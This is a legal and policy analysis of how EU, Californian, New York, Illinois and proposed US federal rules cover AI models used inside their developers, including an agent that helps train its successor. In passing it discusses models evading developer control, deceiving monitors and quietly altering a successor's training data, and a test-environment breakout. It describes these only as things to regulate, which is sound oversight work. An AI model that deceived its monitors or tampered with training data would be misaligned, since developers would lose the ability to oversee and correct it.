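The broad reading calls for caution because Article 2(6) removes a system from the AI Act altogether. Research status under the GDPR relaxes only some rules, such as the limit on how long personal data can be kept, and it comes with safeguards. A definition broad enough for a partial exemption may be too broad for a complete one. This objection also weakens the comparison with chemicals law, since REACH lifts only some obligations too, but less so because the REACH definition is already narrow.

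Both comparisons also assume that AI research can be "scientific research". Pistillo mentions the possibility that Article 2(6) covers AI that serves scientific projects more generally, and was never about research into AI. His example of a purely scientific model is one that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute developed to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. On that reading, the fly model would be exempt and an agent that ran interpretability experiments might not be. The wording doesn't require that reading, since computer science is a science and Article 2(6) is not limited to particular fields. But the point is untested, and Meszaros and colleagues find no harmonised definition of scientific research in EU law. Interoperable Europe, an EU web portal, reported in January 2026 that stakeholders had asked for more detailed guidance on the research exemptions.

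### A general model in a research-only system

Many research systems combine a purpose-built tool with a general-purpose model, so the system may be specifically for scientific research even though the model isn't. For example, a company might take the model behind its chatbot, add laboratory software and use the resulting system only to study insects.

Article 2(6) exempts "AI systems *or* AI models", and Pistillo suggests that the word "or" may allow each to qualify separately. The insect system would then be exempt while its model would not. He notes that another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view. Separate treatment avoids two problems. If a system could qualify only when its model was also purpose-built for research, the exemption would exclude most research systems that use a commercial language model, including harmless ones in universities. If a system's exemption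 also covered its model, a company could exempt its most capable model from the Act by giving it a research-only interface.

The company could also argue that use for research is enough by itself, because Recital 109 excludes people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties on general-purpose models. Pistillo rejects that reading because Article 2(6) requires both development and use for research, and a recital cannot override an article.

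Separate treatment would give the company little relief, since the AI Act's heaviest duties for an internal research agent come from the Act's rules for models. If the company already sells the model in the EU, those duties apply anyway. If the model is used only internally, its status depends on recital 97 and its exception for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product. The insect system would probably fall within that exception. If the system works on the company's next model, the company would again have to argue that developing a product is not essential to providing it.

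## US laws that regulate internal use alongside release

American states have avoided most of these arguments about purpose by regulating internal use directly. California did so first, in September 2025, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. SB 53 uses "deploy" only for release and adds separate duties for models that a company uses itself. It has no research exemption, so a company gains little by describing its internal agent as a research project. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that the law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit rules.

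### What counts as deployment in SB 53

AGORA's database of AI laws and policies includes the law's full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to frontier models, which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the number at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has begun training such a model is a frontier developer, so a company can come under the law before it has anything to release. The law's main duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. We assume that the example agent's developer meets both thresholds.

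Section 22757.11 defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A company can therefore send an unreleased model to an outside testing firm without deploying it.

"Primary" is a looser standard than the "sole purpose" required by the AI Act's research exemption. A test would not necessarily become a deployment if the testing firm also got some useful work out of the model. But the exclusion covers only work on the model itself. If the company lent the example agent to a partner that used it to build a different model, the company would have deployed the agent, because the partner would be using it rather than developing it.

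The company's own engineers are not a third party on any ordinary reading, so the example agent does not count as deployed. It is less clear whether a sister company is a third party, because SB 53 defines "affiliate" but not "third party". The law also defines an AI model as a kind of "system", so a developer has less room than in the EU to argue that the rules cover only the agent or only the model inside it.

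The main duty at deployment is to publish a transparency report, which is due before or when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The example agent's developer never has to publish such a report, and people outside the company might not learn that the agent exists.

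### The duties that apply without a release

SB 53's other duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in the incident:

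- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition lists all four activities, so nobody has to decide whether the example agent's midday programming is development or use. The law covers any catastrophic risk the programming creates in either case.

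Under section 22757.12, a large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the developer's oversight. It must also describe how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

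These requirements specify topics without setting standards, so the company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards. The state can penalise it for failing to follow them. A company with a weak framework could therefore comply, although publishing the framework at least allows outsiders to criticise it.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of the developer's choosing if it notifies the office in writing. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. This gives the authorities regular information about models that have never reached a customer, which the EU's market-based rules do not clearly provide.

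But the office receives only a summary, and SB 53 gives it no express power to demand the underlying assessment. Three months is also a long time between summaries for a system that changes every week. The example agent's developer would produce about 13 versions in that time.

Two other provisions limit a company's control over what outsiders learn. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They also may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General. Both rules apply even before a model is released, so a safety researcher could report dangerous internal use while the model was still secret.

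The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, one such penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### Applying "extensively" to the example agent

The duty to manage risk from internal use applies to any amount of use, so it covers the example agent from its first day. The word "extensively" matters only for deciding when the company must review its assessments and safeguards before it expands that use.

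Suppose three engineers start trying the agent in January. In February, while they are still its only users, the company lets it start training jobs. By April 300 engineers are using it, and in June the company begins training the successor on answers the agent has graded. Extensive use began in February if the test is what the agent is permitted to do, in April if it is how many people use the agent, and in June if it is how much the company relies on the results.

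The February date fits the purpose of the law best, because an agent that can start training jobs could do more damage with three users than a less powerful one with 300. But in ordinary English, "extensively" describes how much people use something, not how powerful it is, so the company would have a good argument for April, two months after the agent got its most dangerous permission.

The law also refers to a *decision* to use the model extensively, but a company may never make one. Access can spread from team to team until most of the company depends on the agent, without any manager having approved extensive use. The company could then claim that no review was ever due. That would be a poor defence, because the framework has to describe how the company handles this review, and it would hardly do so if it didn't specify when the decision is made.

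In practice, the company is the first to define "extensively". Its framework might require a review before more than 50 employees get access, or before an agent can start training jobs. Once the company publishes such a rule, it must follow it, and the Attorney General can enforce its specific terms. If the framework instead set the limit at 5,000 employees, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the framework did not address extensive use at all.

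California's agencies have little power to define "extensively". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to definitions each year, but only those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York's law authorises a new office to make the rules needed to implement it, so that office could define "extensively" without waiting for the legislature.

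SB 53's revenue threshold may create a larger gap than the word "extensively". An AI company with billions of dollars from investors and no products would have little revenue, so it would not be a large frontier developer. It would have to report serious incidents, but not have a framework or send summaries of the risks from internal use. Those two duties cover unreleased models, but only at companies with enough revenue, which usually comes from selling products.

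### Which incidents a company must report

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not they have released the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must include a field for whether the incident was associated with internal use.

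The definition of an incident is narrow. It has four categories:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

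The breach of Hugging Face fits these categories poorly. It was an intrusion into a database, so it does not meet the two categories that require death or injury, and it would fall under the second only if it were part of a far larger disaster. The fourth is the most plausible. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but that exception probably would not apply because OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Someone would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, not just broken out of the test environment, and that the deception demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

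The same problem would arise if the example agent altered the training data for its successor. If the agent hid the change from the company's monitors, the company might have to report it. If the change was a mistake that nobody noticed for months, the company probably would not have to report it, even if the successor turned out to be less safe.

A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

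### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an article from the law firm Wiley, she signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment repealed and replaced the Act's original text, so earlier commentary may refer to provisions that no longer exist.

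The original bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that they had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The final law omits this ban, which would not have stopped the example agent's developer from using the agent internally.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of "deploy" and the phrase "use it extensively internally". Large developers must also send summaries of internal risk every three months unless the state agrees to a different schedule. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The Act defines an incident as California does, so New York gets reports sooner than California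 but on the same kinds of event.

Registration is the main addition. Under section 1428, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the state. Because development alone triggers this requirement, the example agent's developer has to register even if it never sells anything based on the agent. This addresses part of the gap left by the proposed federal Risk Evaluation Act, which has no register of developers. The statement gives the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts. It does not have to list the company's models, so the state would know whom to ask but would not know that the agent existed. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

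New York's law covers only models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A company could keep an internal agent outside the law by locating its developers, users and computers elsewhere, much as a company might close its Dublin office to avoid EU law. But an agent that repaired software on servers in New York would arguably still be operating partly in the state.

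The law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state while they do academic research on AI models. The exemption depends partly on who does the research, so a company can't qualify by showing that its work is scientific.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year after that. Registration starts in 2027, and the subsection on summaries of internal risk has no later start date. Illinois might therefore receive summaries of whatever assessments companies already make before it requires the frameworks meant to guide those assessments. The Act's definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for "researching" a model, which would help a university that studies an unreleased model without testing it for the developer.

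From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this requirement as having no equivalent in California or New York. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The audit covers the whole section that contains the duties on internal use, so an auditor could ask when the example agent's use became extensive under the company's framework and whether the promised review took place.

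The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. If the framework allowed an agent to start training jobs without review, a company that followed it could still pass the audit. The state receives a redacted copy of the report, and the company must publish one as well.

The table includes the proposed federal Risk Evaluation Act for comparison.

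| Duty | What starts it | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, in all three states | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The published report |
| Framework that covers internal use, in all three states | Being a large frontier developer; in Illinois, from 2028 | The published framework |
| Summary of risk from internal use, in all three states | The calendar, normally every three months | A confidential summary |
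| Incident report, in all three states | Discovery of an incident in California; a reasonable belief that one has occurred in New York and Illinois | The date, the reasons it qualifies and a short description |
| Registration, in New York and Illinois | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | The company's identity, offices and main owners |
| Independent audit, in Illinois | Every year from 2028 | A redacted audit report |
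| Participation in federal testing, proposed | Developing an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce | Code, training data, weights and other materials on request |
| Ban on non-compliant deployment, proposed | Release outside the developer's custody | Nothing further |

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the same day that SB 53 became law. Their bill's ban on non-compliant deployment does not cover the example agent, because the agent never leaves its developer's custody.

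However, section 4(a) of the bill also applies to internal systems. It separately requires every covered developer to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over materials on request. A company is covered once it takes steps to start training a system with more than 10²⁶ operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The example agent helps to serve customers, so its developer would probably meet the commerce condition. A company that refused to take part would be fined at least $1 million a day, far more than the state laws allow for most violations.

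However, a company that wanted to sell its system would have to comply or stay out of the market, while one that only used its system internally would face the fine but could keep using it. The bill also doesn't specify what participation involves beyond supplying materials. It directs the programme to "offer" testing, and it does not require developers to register, report incidents or assess a system before their staff start using it.

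The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including an analysis of "automated AI development capabilities". The plan would inform a later law, but it would not itself restrict an agent that was already helping to build its successor.

### SB 53's first year

There is little public evidence about how well SB 53's rules on internal use are working. The summaries that companies send the state are confidential, and California's first annual incident report is not due until January 2027. That report will contain anonymised, combined information about incidents, but it does not have to cover the summaries. If a company's summary gave little detail about how it used an unreleased model, the public would have no obvious way to find out.

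The most detailed assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), which a group led by Scott Singer wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while legislators are still unsure what to require. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The paper calls the law a "critical first step" and notes that it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

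This is a reasonable defence of a law that sets so few standards. A fixed rule on internal agents from early 2025 could have been out of date within a year. But the defence depends on checking what companies report, and that checking is weakest for internal use. Users and outside researchers can test a released model against its transparency report, while for an internal model the state has a summary from the company and whatever employees choose to disclose.

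The Carnegie group accepts that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, receive enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research and development. The concern about incidents is well founded, because the Hugging Face breach fits the law's definition poorly. Some of the contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

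### A federal bill that covers any internal use

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress from Representative Jay Obernolte, takes much of its structure from the state laws. Its July 2026 text defines "deploy" in nearly the same words as SB 53 but drops "extensively". A large developer would have to describe in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards to decide whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally at all. The example agent's developer would need a review before the three engineers began their trial in January, so the timing of the review would not depend on the choice between February and April.

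Companies often use copies of a model before they finish training it, so a strict reading of the bill could require a review before an engineer tried each copy. The Department of Commerce, which would set minimum requirements for frameworks, could avoid this by letting one review cover a series of similar versions.

The bill would also narrow two of SB 53's gaps. A company would count as a large developer if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. That would cover some well-funded companies with few sales, though not one with no revenue. A theft of weights or loss of control would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would be much more likely to count.

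For the largest developers, a licensed verification organisation would judge whether their safeguards were adequate, including for internal use, and report at least every six months. This review would go further than the Illinois audit, because a company could fail even if it had followed its own framework. The group would include developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

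The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could be limited to particular purposes, for instance by stopping the example agent from starting training jobs while letting it continue to repair customer software. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to later versions made by modifying the same weights, including the company's next weekly update.

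None of the three states' provisions on internal use includes a power like this. The power would work better against an agent that was breaking into other companies' computers than against one that was slowly introducing errors into its successor's training data. The danger from those errors might take months to appear, and the Secretary would have to show that it was already "present or impending" before ordering the company to stop.

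## Assessing a system that keeps changing

A test result describes only the tested version of a system, so a certificate may no longer be reliable once the system changes. The example agent changes every week. A January assessment of it is still reliable in March only if the changes in between were harmless or the assessor allowed for them.

### How an internal system moves away from its assessment

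Companies that sell software have a reason to keep it stable, because customers build on it and complain when it behaves differently. Kwon and Casper point out that the developer of an internal system doesn't face this pressure and can keep adjusting the system without announcing a new version.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) sorts changes by where they occur: in the model, the system around it, the safeguards, or the organisation that supervises it. The paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators as well as Apple and Microsoft. The example agent's developer might fine-tune the model, training it further on narrower data such as the company's own code. Kwon and Casper expect such training to make a model much better at navigating a company's internal systems. The developer might also give the agent a web browser or permission to start training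 jobs, loosen a filter, or let one engineer approve work that used to need two.

Of these changes, only fine-tuning alters the weights. A company that assessed every saved version of the model would still overlook the browser, the permission, the filter and the engineer's absence. Permission to start training jobs may not raise the agent's score on any test, but it increases the damage a mistake could do.

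Copying an agent adds to the problem. If the company turns one assessed agent into two, one for customer code and one for grading, and trains each on its own work, the January report describes only the agent they both came from.

A system can also become less safe even though nobody has changed it. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital that uses AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another monitors patients on the ward, using that estimate to adjust how readily it raises an alarm. The first vendor retrains its system on newer data, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system's designers tested it with the old scores, and the new scores mean something slightly different, so the ward system may perform worse. An assessor who looked only at the retrained system would see an improvement. The example agent passes work to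 other AI systems, so an update to any of them could have a similar effect.

### Twelve small changes

Suppose that in January the agent completes 50% of a set of difficult programming tasks, and the company reassesses it whenever a single update raises the success rate by at least 10% relative to the previous version. Twelve weekly updates then each raise the rate by 3% relative to the week before. None reaches the 10% threshold, so the company never reassesses the agent. But the gains compound, and since 1.03 to the power of 12 is 1.426, the success rate has risen by about 43%, to roughly 71% of the tasks.

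The company needs a cumulative baseline, so that it compares each version with the last one it assessed. The gain is then 9.3% after three weeks and 12.6% after four, so the fourth update triggers an assessment. That version becomes the new baseline, and the eighth and twelfth updates also trigger assessments, for a total of three in twelve weeks. Lowering the limit would not solve the problem, because a 5% limit would still miss every update and a 2% limit would trigger an assessment every week.

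Three assessments may still be a lot. If each takes three weeks, the agent is under assessment for three weeks out of every four. The company must either freeze the agent during each assessment or let staff use versions that nobody has finished assessing. Improving at 3% a week, the agent would complete every task by the 24th week, and its score could not rise further. The company would then need harder tasks, and it would have to run the old baseline version on them for a fair comparison, so it has to keep that version in working order.

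Chance also affects the scores. With 400 fresh tasks in each test, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 2.5 percentage points. A weekly gain of 1.5 points is hard to distinguish from that noise, but the 21-point gain since January is clear. Noise can also cause false alarms, since an agent that had not changed would appear to have gained 10% or more in about 8% of comparisons with its baseline. The company can reduce false alarms by using more tasks, which costs money, or accept some unnecessary assessments.

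A success rate would also not reflect the new permission to start training jobs. The baseline therefore has to include the agent's tools, permissions, safeguards and connections to other systems, and the company has to compare each copy with its last assessed ancestor.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system reaches the market or enters service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Recital 128 mentions a new operating system or software architecture as a change that may affect compliance.

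Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

On that reading, the provider compares the combined effect of all updates with the initial assessment. If the example agent were high-risk and its provider had assessed it for success rates up to 55%, the fourth update would take it to 56%, outside the assessment. But the definition refers to "a change", so a provider could argue that it should judge each update separately. CERRE generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, because companies might otherwise avoid improving their systems. But it suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodically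 checking whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, and weigh this against the extra work for companies.

The provider also decides how many later changes to anticipate in its initial assessment. CERRE describes a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants and regularly retrains it on the past year's applications. Retraining might make the system slightly less accurate for some demographic groups. Whether that is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor anticipated it in the initial assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but allows for more changes later.

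As of June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests learning from the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under that draft, assessing a software update includes checking whether it makes new kinds of attack possible. By that standard, the agent's permission to start training jobs would matter more than a 3% gain in task success.

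The example agent is not high-risk, so none of this applies to it. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, which leaves nothing to compare a later version with. If the company also gave the agent a high-risk use, its obligations could depend on when the system entered service. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, under the Digital Omnibus the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service before the new deadlines only if their designs change significantly afterwards. A company that updates its system weekly would have to decide when many small changes amounted to a significant one.

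### Approving changes in advance

US medical-device law has a more developed way of handling planned changes. In 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

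For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it twice a year on scans from more hospitals. The plan could allow a new version only if it missed no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of scans. If the maker later wanted the program to detect tumours as well, the plan would not cover that change.

A plan for the example agent might allow weekly training on graded answers as long as the success rate stayed below an agreed limit and the agent passed tests that check whether it evades its monitors. New permissions would need separate approval. This would suit changes that repeat every week, but the company could plan only for changes it could predict, and developers often discover what a model can do after they have trained it. A plan for one system can also leave out its effects on other systems. In CERRE's hospital example, the vendor's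 update follows a change control plan but may still disrupt the ward system.

The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, but under the AI Act, providers of most listed high-risk systems carry out the initial assessment themselves. A company that writes, approves and applies its own plan has an incentive to set loose limits.

### One model from the first training run onwards

The rules for general-purpose models treat change differently. Under the Commission's guidelines, Orrick explains, everything the original provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts is part of the same life cycle and never creates a new model. This includes fine-tuning after release. The example agent's 52 weekly versions therefore legally contain one model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission's preliminary guidelines would instead have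 recognised a distinct model if the provider's own modifications used more than about 3 × 10²¹ operations.

The final guidelines keep a compute threshold only for other companies that modify the model. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the company's duties then cover only the modification. If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, another company could use almost 10²⁵ operations to modify it without becoming a provider. But compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm article, reports cases where fine-tuning quickly made a material difference to a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute.

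Treating all of a provider's versions as one model prevents the provider from escaping its duties by presenting each update as a new, unfinished model. The provider must also keep its technical documentation up to date throughout the life cycle. But these updates never create a new model that would prompt a fresh assessment. A successor with its own pre-training run would start a new life cycle, so a company that kept improving the same weights for three years would still have the original model.

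The duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 does cover gradual change, because the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is cumulative. If the agent's model had used 9 × 10²⁴ operations and each weekly update added 10²³, it would pass the threshold in the eleventh week. The company would have two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when it knew that the model would pass the threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that the notification must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated.

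If the Commission rejects a provider's argument that its internal model does not present systemic risks, the extra duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, which may be during training. CERRE also points out that recital 97's exception for inessential internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. A research-only model could therefore lose the exception by passing the threshold in an ordinary weekly update. The provider notifies the Commission only once, though, so the notification would not cover anything the agent learned to do later.

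### What the Code of Practice requires before release

The Code of Practice deals most directly with models that change. Pistillo notes that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk, so the example agent's work on its successor is relevant to any assessment under it.

According to Kwon and Casper, Measure 1.2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter applies throughout the life cycle and requires further evaluations when a model passes set points in training compute, inference compute (the computing used to produce answers) or affordances (its tools and access). A new permission can therefore prompt an evaluation even if the weights stay the same. This suits the example agent much better than a rule based only on training compute.

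Signatories also prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, a detailed account of a model and its risks. Under Measure 7.1, they describe the model and its uses, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Under Measure 7.3, they report the results of their risk assessment and outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months. An authority could learn much about a dual-role system from this report, but companies have to provide it only when they place the model on the market.

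Kwon and Casper observe that before then, the AI Office mainly receives the company's Safety and Security Framework, a "high-level description" of its processes. The example agent's developer could evaluate the agent five times under Measure 1.2 without routinely sending the Office any of the results. It would have to report earlier only if internal use counted as placing the model on the market, and whether it does is unsettled.

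The table assumes that the Act covers the system or model and that the provider has signed the Code.

| Rule | What prompts action | Does it apply before release? |
|---|---|---|
| New conformity assessment for a high-risk system | A substantial modification | Only if the system is already in service, which may include the developer's own use |
| Notification to the Commission | Reaching 10²⁵ operations, or knowing that the model will | Yes |
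| Evaluations under Measure 1.2 | Set points in compute or affordances | Yes |
| Model Report under Measures 7.1 and 7.3 | Placing the model on the market | No |
| Updated Model Report under Measure 7.6 | A material change | No, because there is no report to update |
| Serious incident report | A serious incident | Yes |

Measure 7.6 requires a provider to update its report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety justification. Kwon and Casper cite additional tools and increased inference compute as examples. The measure also requires updates at least every six months for a provider's most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. This six-month requirement limits how long small changes can accumulate without a report, but it doesn't cover models that stay inside the company.

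The AI Office also told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that analysis of actual use could be part of post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5 and inform the risk assessment, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). A developer could collect similar evidence about its internal agent quite easily, since the users are its own staff.

### Who decides whether a change is material

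Kwon and Casper object that the provider decides which changes are material. If it describes each small improvement as immaterial, their combined effect may never trigger a reassessment, and an authority has to rely on the company's own reporting. They find the same weakness in California and New York, where companies write their own criteria for when a change to a model requires new disclosures, although periodic summaries of internal risk are due regardless.

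The wording of Measure 7.6 is stricter than this objection implies. "Reasonable grounds" is an objective standard, so a provider's sincere belief that nothing important has changed is not enough. A provider must also compare the current system with the earlier safety justification, not with last week's version. If the example agent's developer had justified its safeguards because the agent completed only half of the difficult tasks, a rate of 71% could undermine that justification, however gradually the agent had reached it. A provider that looked at each 3% gain separately would be misapplying the measure.

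But somebody outside the company has to discover the mistake. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Their methods and baselines differ, which makes results hard to compare. The paper also finds limited visibility into how providers respond to new findings before and after deployment. This is evidence for Kwon and Casper's concern, although it covers only one kind of risk.

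The Commission has gained some means of checking since Kwon and Casper wrote their paper in early 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information to model providers on 29 August. Some concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Providers can face fines for incorrect or misleading answers, and the Office can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient. The Office could ask about every change since a model's last assessment, but it would first need to know that an internal model existed.

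Companies can also separate the people who judge a change from those who want it. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by the European Commission's digital policy department, DG CNECT, explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The team that depends on the example agent should not be the only one to decide whether Friday's update was material. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but everyone involved might still work for the same company.

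AI companies will have to judge some updates themselves, because no authority could review every company's weekly updates before staff used them. Mandatory prior approval would also delay updates that fixed safety problems. It would be more practical for inspectors to check the companies' judgements afterwards. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep auditable records of modifications and evaluations. If the example agent's developer kept its January baseline and recorded each week's results on comparable tasks, an inspector could find the 43% gain in a few minutes. The inspector could not calculate that gain from only twelve separate statements that each update was immaterial.

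## Dual-use, hybrid and other legal statuses for things with two purposes

Good records would also show how the example agent divides its work. Suppose that over one year it uses 60% of its compute for customer service, such as repairing the code that customers rely on, and 40% for research, such as writing training code and grading answers. Even if nobody disputes these figures, lawyers still need a rule for their legal consequences. Other fields of law have several such rules for things that can have two purposes, such as stents, farmhouses and nuclear reactors.

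### What "dual-use" already means

Calling such an agent "dual-use" could be confusing because the term already has a meaning in export control. There, including in the EU's Regulation 2021/821, dual-use items are goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military ends. A machine tool precise enough to make parts for nuclear centrifuges can need an export licence even if the buyer only makes bicycles.

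President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the term differently. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

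Neither meaning of "dual-use" describes a system that is in operation and does development work at the same time. An agent that answers billing questions and cleans training data has both roles, but it may have no military value and no dangerous abilities. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent might be used only to answer customers' questions.

The two definitions show that law can classify a thing by what it can do, regardless of its stage. The 2023 order required reports from companies developing or intending to develop a dual-use foundation model, so its duties could begin before there was anything to release. Legislators would need a different kind of rule to classify a system by what it is used for.

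### The more important purpose

A drug-coated stent combines a device, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open, with a drug to stop the artery narrowing again. The FDA has separate centres for drugs, devices and biological products such as vaccines, and Congress requires it to put one centre in charge of each combination product, based on the product's "primary mode of action".

The law left "primary mode of action" undefined until the FDA published the rule *Definition of Primary Mode of Action of a Combination Product* (2005) in the Federal Register. The primary mode is the one expected to contribute most to the product's overall intended therapeutic effects. For the stent, that is holding the artery open, so the device centre leads the review.

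The FDA acknowledged that some cases are much harder. Companies usually request a designation very early in development, when they and the agency may not yet know which action will matter most. Some products also have two separate actions, neither subordinate to the other. A contact lens that corrects vision and releases a glaucoma drug would be an example.

The FDA's fallback rule for these products is in *Designated agency component* (1991), part of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The FDA assigns the product to the centre that already regulates combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness. If no centre does, the product goes to the one with the most expertise in the most significant safety and effectiveness questions it raises.

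The FDA's definition depends on how much a component contributes to the result, not on its share of the product. The stent's drug weighs very little but could still have been the main treatment. Similarly, customer service is not necessarily the example agent's primary purpose just because it uses the most compute. The developer might value the 40% spent on research more highly, because that work shapes every later model. The fallback gives a clearer answer. If the most serious safety questions concern the agent's ability to alter training runs, the authority that understands AI research should lead, regardless of how the compute is divided.

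A mistaken designation at the FDA does limited damage, because a product's primary mode of action decides only which centre leads the review. That centre can consult the others, and the FDA can require separate applications. Combination products also have their own rules on manufacturing and on safety reporting after sale, which the FDA lists in *Acts, Rules and Regulations*.

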